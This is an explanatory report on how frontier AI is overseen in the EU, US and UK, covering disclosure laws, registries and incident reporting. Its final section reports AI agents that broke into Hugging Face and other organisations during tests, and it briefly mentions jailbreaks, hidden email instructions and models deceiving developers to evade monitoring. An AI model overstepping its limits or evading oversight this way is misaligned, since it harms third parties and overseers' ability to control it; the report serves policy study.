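# Governance functions for frontier AI: visibility, verification, enforcement and enabling

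## What the four functions are and who performs them

Frontier AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices that governments and companies use to try to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that trains it is its developer, or "provider" in EU law. An oversight body is a public authority, or a private body acting under public authority, that watches, checks, sanctions or assists developers. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all have such bodies, but their powers differ considerably.

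The work of overseeing frontier AI falls into four kinds. *Visibility* is an oversight body's knowledge of which models exist, what they can do, how developers safeguard them and what has gone wrong. *Verification* is checking, by someone other than the developer, whether a claim is true or whether a model or company meets a standard (any stated requirement they can be judged against). *Enforcement* is imposing consequences for a breach, from a corrective order or a fine to removing the model from the market. *Enabling* is help that makes compliance or safe experimentation easier, such as guidance, codes and supervised trials. This division is a tool for analysis that no statute sets out, and one body often performs several of the functions.

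Suppose a developer testing a new model discovers that it can break into hospital networks with little human help. The developer reports this to the regulator and describes the filters that are supposed to block such requests. This gives the regulator visibility, but only of what the developer told it. An outside laboratory then performs verification by attacking the filters, and gets past them in an afternoon. The regulator orders the developer to repair the filters before selling access to anyone else, which is enforcement. Some months later, the regulator performs the enabling function by publishing guidance on how to test such filters, so that other developers know what it expects. Any of these steps can fail to happen. For example, a regulator may receive a report but have no right to test the filters, or may have a test result that shows a serious problem but no power to issue orders.

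The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission was asking because, although the companies had filed incident reports, it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information always come first and investigations may follow, so the case was still at the visibility stage.

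### Where the division comes from

The division grows out of Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with twenty-four authors from universities, think tanks and companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them. They proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- processes for setting safety standards;
- registration and reporting requirements that give regulators visibility;
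- mechanisms to ensure compliance, which run from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can punish breaches, to licences.

Visibility carries over almost unchanged. Verification has no block of its own, and audits appear once as a way for regulators to learn about a company and again as a power an enforcer needs. Standard-setting is better treated as a precondition, because testers and enforcers need a requirement to measure against, whoever wrote it (in the EU, much of the detail is in a Code of Practice). Enabling appears only in brief remarks about guidance on existing rules, computing resources for academics, and subsidies to limit compliance costs for smaller organisations.

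The paper derives these blocks from three problems. One, which it calls the unexpected capabilities problem, is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as its developer adds computation and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The paper's examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges a dispute over whether such jumps are real. Capabilities also grow after release, when customers train the model further on their own data, connect it to search engines and other tools, or discover that it does better when they ask it to reason step by step. Nobody can test in advance for every task that a general-purpose model might perform, so a regulator that examines a model only on release day will miss some of its capabilities.

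The deployment safety problem concerns safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding ways around these refusals, for instance with "jailbreak" prompts or with instructions hidden in an email that an AI assistant will process. Harm also depends on context, since the same persuasive copy is useful in a company newsletter and harmful in a propaganda campaign, and the developer cannot know during training how people will use it. So a developer's assurance that its safeguards work is fairly weak evidence until someone else has tried to break them.

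Proliferation is another problem. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), when someone steals the weights, or when a rival reproduces the model's capabilities. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. A Stanford group then adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, although later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. Proliferation is the most difficult of these problems for enforcement, because an order to withdraw a model does not remove the copies that other people already hold.

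Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to cover a model's whole life, including development. Later events support that conclusion, although their worry about the period before release was mainly theft, leaks and internal use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Because verification can itself be hazardous, an oversight body needs visibility of the tests as well as their results.

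The white paper also argues for restraint. It warns that premature rules could become hard to change, that heavy ones could burden the research that makes models safer, and that industry can easily capture a regulator without its own expertise. It recommends early investment in standards, testing methods and expert staff, and the lightest possible burden on firms with few resources. These recommendations are about the closest the paper comes to a theory of enabling.

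### Other ways to divide the work

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the white paper, later divided the subject differently. In his 2025 essay *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, he argues that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. His "evidence" combines visibility with verification and includes companies' own disclosures, outside assessment, and whistleblower protection. His "incentives" go well beyond enforcement. He would prefer a federal law with fines, but he also lists procurement rules, insurance premiums, investors' checks before a large loan, and consumer scorecards. His scheme is better on this point, because a division built around oversight bodies leaves little room for an insurer who charges careless developers more.

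Brundage says the triad is incomplete because it leaves out technical solutions, society's resilience to misuse and accidents, ways of knowing who the leading developers are (by tracking high-end computing hardware, for example) and processes for sharing incidents. The last two belong to visibility. Neither the triad nor his list of omissions includes help with compliance. A reward for meeting a standard gives a company a reason to try but doesn't show it how.

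In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) apply three mechanisms (registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement) to five components of AI: people and organisations, algorithms, data, computing and energy. The resulting grid is useful for spotting gaps in a country's law. They call the mechanisms "regulatory enablers", meaning the ways regulators put rules into effect, not assistance to developers. The mechanisms also leave out standard-setting. Gao and colleagues claim a close fit with the 2023 white paper, but this is doubtful because the three elements they take from it (self-regulation, supervisory powers and licences) are all options within its compliance block.

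Their decision to place audits and inspections under enforcement is more troublesome. It works for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which both inspects and punishes, but in AI the two powers are often held separately. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues' scheme has four parts (risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with monitoring for breaches, and incident reporting). They explicitly limit it to reducing risk, so it also leaves out enabling.

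A small case suggests why the omission matters. An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta that day, and that it has also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies. The ban concerns frontier models only indirectly, but a description of the Commission's work that included the requests and left out the guidelines would omit part of how companies learn what the law requires.

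### Which models and developers the laws cover

To decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, most legislators have used training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication). EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity measures, as Gao and colleagues summarise. The 10^25 threshold marks only this stricter tier, although a legal analysis on Mondaq describes it as the EU's threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. Developers of general-purpose models below it have still had to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, according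 to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois all draw the line at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. A footnote in the 2023 white paper gives the same figure, for a model trained with perhaps more computation than any before it. A common rule of thumb shows how far apart the two thresholds are:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

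Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

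Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the definition to include other features, because better data and algorithms can produce a highly capable model with less computation. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), US federal agencies instead develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures something people worry about, but outsiders can't see where the threshold is.

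California and Illinois also classify developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and one with gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer". In Illinois, both must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework (the developer's own account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and undergo annual audits. The revenue threshold reduces paperwork for small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could train a model above the compute threshold and have only the lighter duties. The EU's systemic-risk tier has no revenue condition.

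### The bodies and their powers

The EU AI Office has the broadest set of functions. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, for which the Office acts, has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office also does enabling work. At a November meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, it gave updates on both its enforcement and its innovation work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A Scientific Panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can alert the Office to a risk and advise it on evaluations, but it cannot sanction anyone.

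American states split the work between an agency that receives information and an attorney general who goes to court. California's developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General sues for civil penalties. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will receive information under a law that takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General both receive incident reports. Verification there falls to private firms, because large developers must admit independent auditors from 2028. The agency and the Attorney General may both ask for the auditors' reports.

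Federal AI governance has changed more in name than in powers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The order imposes nothing on private parties (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). CAISSI's mandate covers guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national-security risks (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), but it includes no power to sanction. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements that provide for evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

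It is uncertain how much CAISSI can do with this mandate. According to an Associated Press story in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials are to leave for the White House.

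Executive Order 14409 also gives the NSA and other agencies a part in testing. Developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but under the order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The newer Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, coordinates agencies and has 120 days to report to the President. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, which bears directly on visibility.

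The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers give it access to and publishes research and testing tools. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, according to Associated Press figures. Like CAISSI, it cannot order a developer to do anything.

In the table, a dash means that the body's AI statute or published mandate does not assign it that function.

| Body | Visibility | Verification | Enforcement | Enabling |
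|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (for the Commission) | Information requests, incident reports | Evaluates models | Orders, fines, market restrictions | Guidelines, Code of Practice |
| EU Scientific Panel | Alerts the AI Office to risks | Advises on evaluations | – | Advises on methods |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports | – | – | – |
| California Attorney General | – | – | Civil penalties, through the courts | – |
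| New York Department of Financial Services (AI office) | Developers' disclosures, incident reports | – | – | – |
| New York Attorney General | – | – | Civil penalties, through the courts | – |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Incident reports, audit reports on request | Private auditors, from 2028 | – | – |
| Illinois Attorney General | Incident reports, audit reports on request | Private auditors, from 2028 | Civil penalties | – |
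| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | Voluntary agreements | Unclassified evaluations | – | Guidelines, voluntary standards |
| NSA and partner agencies | Voluntary access before release | Classified cyber benchmark | – | Share assessments with developers |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Report on AI risks | – | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary access | Tests models | – | Research and testing tools |

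## Routine disclosure to regulators and the public

A developer knows more about its model than anyone who has to judge it, because it has the training data, the internal test results and the record of what went wrong during development. Outsiders mostly see the finished product. Other industries have this problem too, but *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that it is worse for frontier AI. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use public science to predict how it will perform. Patents, which protect many older technologies, require inventors to publish how their inventions work. AI companies rely instead on trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements, and university laboratories cannot reproduce the largest models to experiment on them. As a result, most of what governments know about these models is what the companies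 have chosen to disclose.

Disclosure cannot fully inform regulators and the public, because a model's behaviour can surprise its developer too. Hadfield mentions a model that began advising users with marital troubles to hire a hitman after researchers trained it further on examples of insecure computer code. A developer can't report a behaviour like that until someone has found it. A duty to disclose makes the company share what it already knows, and it produces new knowledge only if it also pushes the company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

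### Three audiences

Researchers, journalists, customers and investors can use public disclosures to compare what a company promised with what it did, and to compare one company with another. They can then complain, write about what they find or take their business elsewhere. Rivals and attackers can also read public documents, so these tend to contain the least detail.

A regulator can receive confidential filings from several developers and compare them, which no developer can do. How much it learns from the filings depends on its staff. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list four qualities that a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence. They write that governments have yet to build this combination.

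A downstream company that builds hospital software on another company's model needs to know what the model does badly and which uses its developer forbids, but has little use for a list of data centres. EU law entitles downstream companies to separate disclosures, while the American state laws leave them to rely on what the developer publishes.

### During training and at release

The earliest duty comes from the EU and can begin before a model is finished. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company that has booked computing time for a very large training run presumably knows well in advance that the model will meet the threshold. The developer must include evidence that the threshold has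 been or will be met, and may argue against the classification. If the Commission discovers a systemic-risk model that it was not notified about, it can designate the model itself, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

From a notification, the Commission learns that a model exists and is above the threshold, but not how it behaves. For information about behaviour, the Commission depends mainly on Article 53, which the online guide *EU AI Act* quotes in part. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date and provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They do not have to file it unless asked, so the Office has to know what to ask for and when.

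Article 53 also requires developers to give information to downstream companies and to publish a summary of their training content that follows an AI Office template, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. A common template should make it easier to compare developers' summaries. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who holds copies of the documentation and deals with the authorities.

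These duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might therefore have little to disclose under the act.

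In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to set up governance programmes before they began training the most expensive models. An analysis for the California State Assembly linked the bill to an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The bill's successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Another Assembly analysis describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

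The text of SB 53, which the archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous;
- the safeguards it applies then;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
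- the risks of using models inside the company.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so a company that dropped a commitment without disclosing it would be breaking the law.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These items give almost no information about the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. They may include all this in a system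 card, the document companies usually issue with a new model. Because the law allows developers to publish the report at release, customers may already be using the model before anyone outside the company has read about its risks.

The statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" also limits what developers must disclose. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. Thousands of small frauds totalling the same amount would fall outside the definition, so the developer would not have to summarise any assessment of them.

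### Risks from internal use

A report at release comes too late for anything that happens while a company is still using the model privately. For example, the incidents that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about in November began in test environments. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the disclosure under the law that outsiders could least easily reproduce themselves, and Article 53 has no obvious equivalent.

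The duty is loose. A developer may replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the Office in writing. It must summarise "any assessment", which leaves unclear what happens if it hasn't made one, although its framework must describe how it assesses internal use and the law requires it to follow that framework. SB 53 requires the Office to review safety incident reports and expressly allows it to pass them on, but does neither for the quarterly summaries. A developer could therefore submit a worrying summary, as the law requires, without it reaching anyone able to interpret it.

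### What New York and Illinois add

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that its duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a narrower, amended version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as closer to California's law but with marked differences. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

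Most of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53 word for word, and the differences mostly favour the regulator. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer needs the agreement of the new office within the Department of Financial Services to submit its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The office may share those summaries with other government bodies and write rules that require further disclosure, including the filing of frameworks.

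New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or has done so in the past five years, while a listed company must list only holders of at least half. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of those who have filed, and the developers share the office's running costs. The statute doesn't require the statement to cover how many models a company has or what they can do, though the office may ask for more information.

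Illinois requires the same kind of statement, renewed yearly. An earlier version of the bill would also have required the state's emergency agency to publish a list of filers. The main new disclosure requirement is that large developers must provide the risk summaries in their release reports in machine-readable form, to help others verify claims about models. This could make comparison much easier, but only if companies use the same categories, which the law doesn't prescribe.

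The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the clauses on release reports and quarterly summaries have no starting date of their own, so on a plain reading they apply from 2027. Yet the release report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. This may not matter much in practice, since the same companies already need a framework in California. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard.

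In the table, "large developers" are the large frontier developers of the state laws.

| Disclosure | Content | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (Article 52) | Proof that the model meets the systemic-risk condition | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will |
| EU technical documentation (Article 53) | Current documentation of the model | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
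| EU downstream information (Article 53) | Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | While the model is on the market |
| EU training summary (Article 53) | Content used for training | Public | While the model is on the market |
| State safety framework (large developers) | How the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Public | California since 2026, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028; yearly review |
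| State transparency report | Uses and restrictions; from large developers, also risk summaries | Public | At or before release; California since 2026, New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| State internal-use summary (large developers) | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State agency, in confidence | Every three months or on another schedule; California since 2026, New York and Illinois from 2027 |
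| New York disclosure statement (large developers) | Identity, owners, contacts | Department of Financial Services | From 2027, every two years and after changes |
| Illinois disclosure statement (large developers) | Identity, owners, contacts | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | From 2027, yearly and after changes |

### Model registries

A model registry would put much of this information in one place. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a national database in which developers would have to enter each qualifying model before public deployment. An entry would contain:

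- the developer's details and whether the model is open-source;
- the model's size, general architecture and training computation;
- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- the hardware and security measures;
- the results of the developer's own evaluations;
- the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release.

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. To save work, they could group models into families and maintain full information only for the most capable ones.

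McKernon and colleagues insist that registration should involve no licence and no mandatory standard. A developer would report what it knows, however unflattering, and could then release the model. Separating registration from licensing lets a government start collecting information before it has decided what counts as safe enough. It also gives a developer less reason to conceal a bad result, because the result cannot block release. Hadfield, who first proposed such a registry with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023, explains that they set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because that was the limit of governments' knowledge, and that they weren't claiming danger began there.

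The comparisons with other industries are better evidence for registries in general than for this separation. McKernon and colleagues cite the US registers of drugs and medical devices, the EU's REACH system for chemicals made or imported above a tonne a year, and the American programme for dangerous biological agents, whose officials inspect laboratories to confirm what they have declared. But US drug registration supports approval before sale, and REACH requires special authorisation for the most worrying substances. In these fields the register is one part of a stricter system, so its success there is weak evidence that a register would work on its own.

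Hadfield's own version also moves some way back towards licensing. She wants commercial buyers to face penalties if they fail to check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new recruit may legally work. Buyers would then help enforce the registry, including against foreign developers. The government would also gain an "off-switch", because suspending a model's registration would stop lawful purchases. Registration would be automatic, but the power to suspend it would make it close to a revocable licence. A developer with an alarming test result would therefore have reason to worry that reporting it could lead to suspension.

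Existing law provides only parts of a registry. The EU's notification duty applies to individual models, but most of the detail stays with the developer until the AI Office requests it. The New York and Illinois statements will cover companies rather than individual models. Combining notification for each model with even a short version of McKernon and colleagues' list would give regulators considerably more information than either the EU or the state rules do.

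### Giving different recipients different information

Kolt and colleagues sort information into three categories based on who needs to know it. Details of development and deployment, such as architecture, computation, training data and upcoming training runs, would go only to governments. The second category, risks and harms, and the third, safeguards, would go to governments, other participating developers and independent experts in universities and civil society. Developers would receive information from the others only if they contributed their own, a rule the paper calls reciprocity. This gives each company a reason to join, since a rival may have discovered a danger that its own tests missed.

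Kolt and colleagues illustrate the division with cybersecurity. A government would learn which cloud providers and data centres a developer uses for training. The wider group would see the results of attempts to break into the developer's systems, and descriptions of incidents in which a model found new software vulnerabilities. They concede that the categories overlap. For example, a new method for making a model behave safely is a safeguard that everyone would benefit from knowing, but it may also be a commercial advantage.

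Hadfield co-wrote both this paper and the registry report, so the three proposals are not independent endorsements of one another. Kolt worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of his co-authors. This may help explain why the paper takes account of what companies would refuse to share.

### Trade secrets

Developers have an interest in secrecy. A competitor that learned what is in a rival's training data or the details of its methods could save a great deal of money, and fear of this could lead companies to make their filings as vague as the law permits.

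Confidential filing addresses most of this concern when the recipient is a regulator. Hadfield points out that tax authorities routinely see commercial details that never become public, and she would keep registry entries confidential to the government. California, New York and Illinois exempt the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The remaining worry is a leak, which is more a reason to improve the agency's security than to withhold information from it.

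The objection has more force against publication, where the state laws rely on redaction. A developer may remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This compromise is reasonable, but it has an obvious weakness, which is that the developer decides what to redact and the disclosure provisions don't give the agency a routine right to see the redacted text. Even in Illinois, where outside auditors will see unredacted material, the agency's copy of their report may have redactions. A regulator with automatic access to the full text could judge whether the developer's trade secret claims were honest, without exposing the information to rivals.

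### Dangerous details

Some information is risky no matter who holds it. An account of how a model helped someone work with a pathogen could guide others trying to do the same, and a description of security measures could help a thief. Filing confidentially reduces this risk but creates more copies. From 2027, a large developer may be sending similar summaries to agencies in three states, each with its own systems and staff. The statutes require precautions and restrict access to people who are authorised or need to know, but an emergency-management agency is not an obvious place to keep such material.

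Tiered access is better, provided that the tiers depend on how dangerous the information is. In Kolt and colleagues' scheme, they depend mostly on commercial value. Training methods go only to governments, whereas evidence that a model can help develop weapons also goes to rival companies and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues do require the experts to have strong information security, and suggest that developers could send the most sensitive findings to selected agencies. A stricter version would give specialist biosecurity or cybersecurity agencies the full finding and everyone else a warning that omits the method.

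### Paperwork without insight

Developers can also disclose a lot without anyone learning much, as with the seven basic items in a California transparency report or summaries that each company writes in its own format. The California legislature justified SB 53 partly by saying that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It gave no measurements of how incomplete the earlier reports had been, so it is hard to judge improvement since. The law lists subjects to cover but provides no common template, so two lawful reports may still be impossible to compare. New York's office could correct this with its rule-making power.

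Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosure requirements may lead some developers to test less rigorously, because the results could damage their reputation or help someone sue them. They suggest removing names before sharing reports with other companies, and protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part. Neither measure would help if a company never runs the test. Requiring specific tests would help, but that means setting standards, which proposals for disclosure alone deliberately leave out.

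A modest disclosure regime would probably cost large frontier developers little. They can reuse their system cards, and Hadfield argues that having to describe a model to the government makes a company keep better track of what it is building. It may be harder to find people outside the companies who can read the filings, notice that an evaluation is missing and ask about it.

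## Incident reports, whistleblowers and information requests

Developers submit the filings described so far on a schedule and choose the wording themselves. An oversight body needs other sources to learn about accidents and concealed problems. California and the EU both require developers to report serious incidents within days, and both protect employees who report wrongdoing. In the EU, business customers can also complain, and the Commission can demand information. All of these routes depend on someone noticing the problem, which can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to notice what its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had done.

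### What developers must report, and how soon

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
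- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Under New York's RAISE Act, the usual limit will be 72 hours.

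A Californian report can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The Office must review developers' reports. It or the Attorney General may then pass them to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office must also produce an anonymised summary every year.

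The definition leaves out most near misses. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft as such until someone was hurt. This threshold is strange, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

The AI Act has a wider definition and a vaguer deadline. Under Article 55, the developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, sets time limits for the first report:

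- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A server breach has to be reported sooner than a death, presumably because an attack can spread to other victims while the developer is still investigating.

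These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report with an analysis of causes within 60 days.

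Only companies that sign the Code take on these deadlines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must therefore report "without undue delay", a standard whose exact meaning is not yet settled.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

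Hugging Face runs a platform on which programmers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the intrusion at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the likely attackers were agents it had been testing. Anyone, including officials in Brussels, could therefore read about the intrusion for four days before OpenAI knew of its own likely role.

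OpenAI made its role public later that month. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), so the public learned of some of the incidents months after they happened.

The Commission seems to have heard earlier. According to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it "bilaterally before they become public". A day earlier, Soares had quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complaining that Europe's response to the Hugging Face intrusion had been "silence". Both accounts can be true, since outsiders cannot see a confidential briefing. But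 that confidentiality also means the evidence for the early warning is the word of unnamed officials, who gave no date for it. If OpenAI's five days under the Code ran from 20 July, its first report was due on 25 July, but outsiders cannot check whether it met that deadline.

Virkkunen's admission in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press need not conflict with what the officials said in July. They were discussing the two companies' best-known incidents, whereas she was describing several months and more companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, at a meeting of scientific experts on 9 October, she also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testers. The Commission may have had advance notice of the incidents that made headlines in July and still have missed others. Virkkunen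 did not identify the cases, so it is impossible to say who failed to report them, or whether anyone had a duty to.

According to ECO, she explained that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. That is more worrying than a late filing would be. A reporting deadline cannot help, because it starts only once the developer knows about the incident. Even if the five days had run from the start of the intrusion, they would have expired on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

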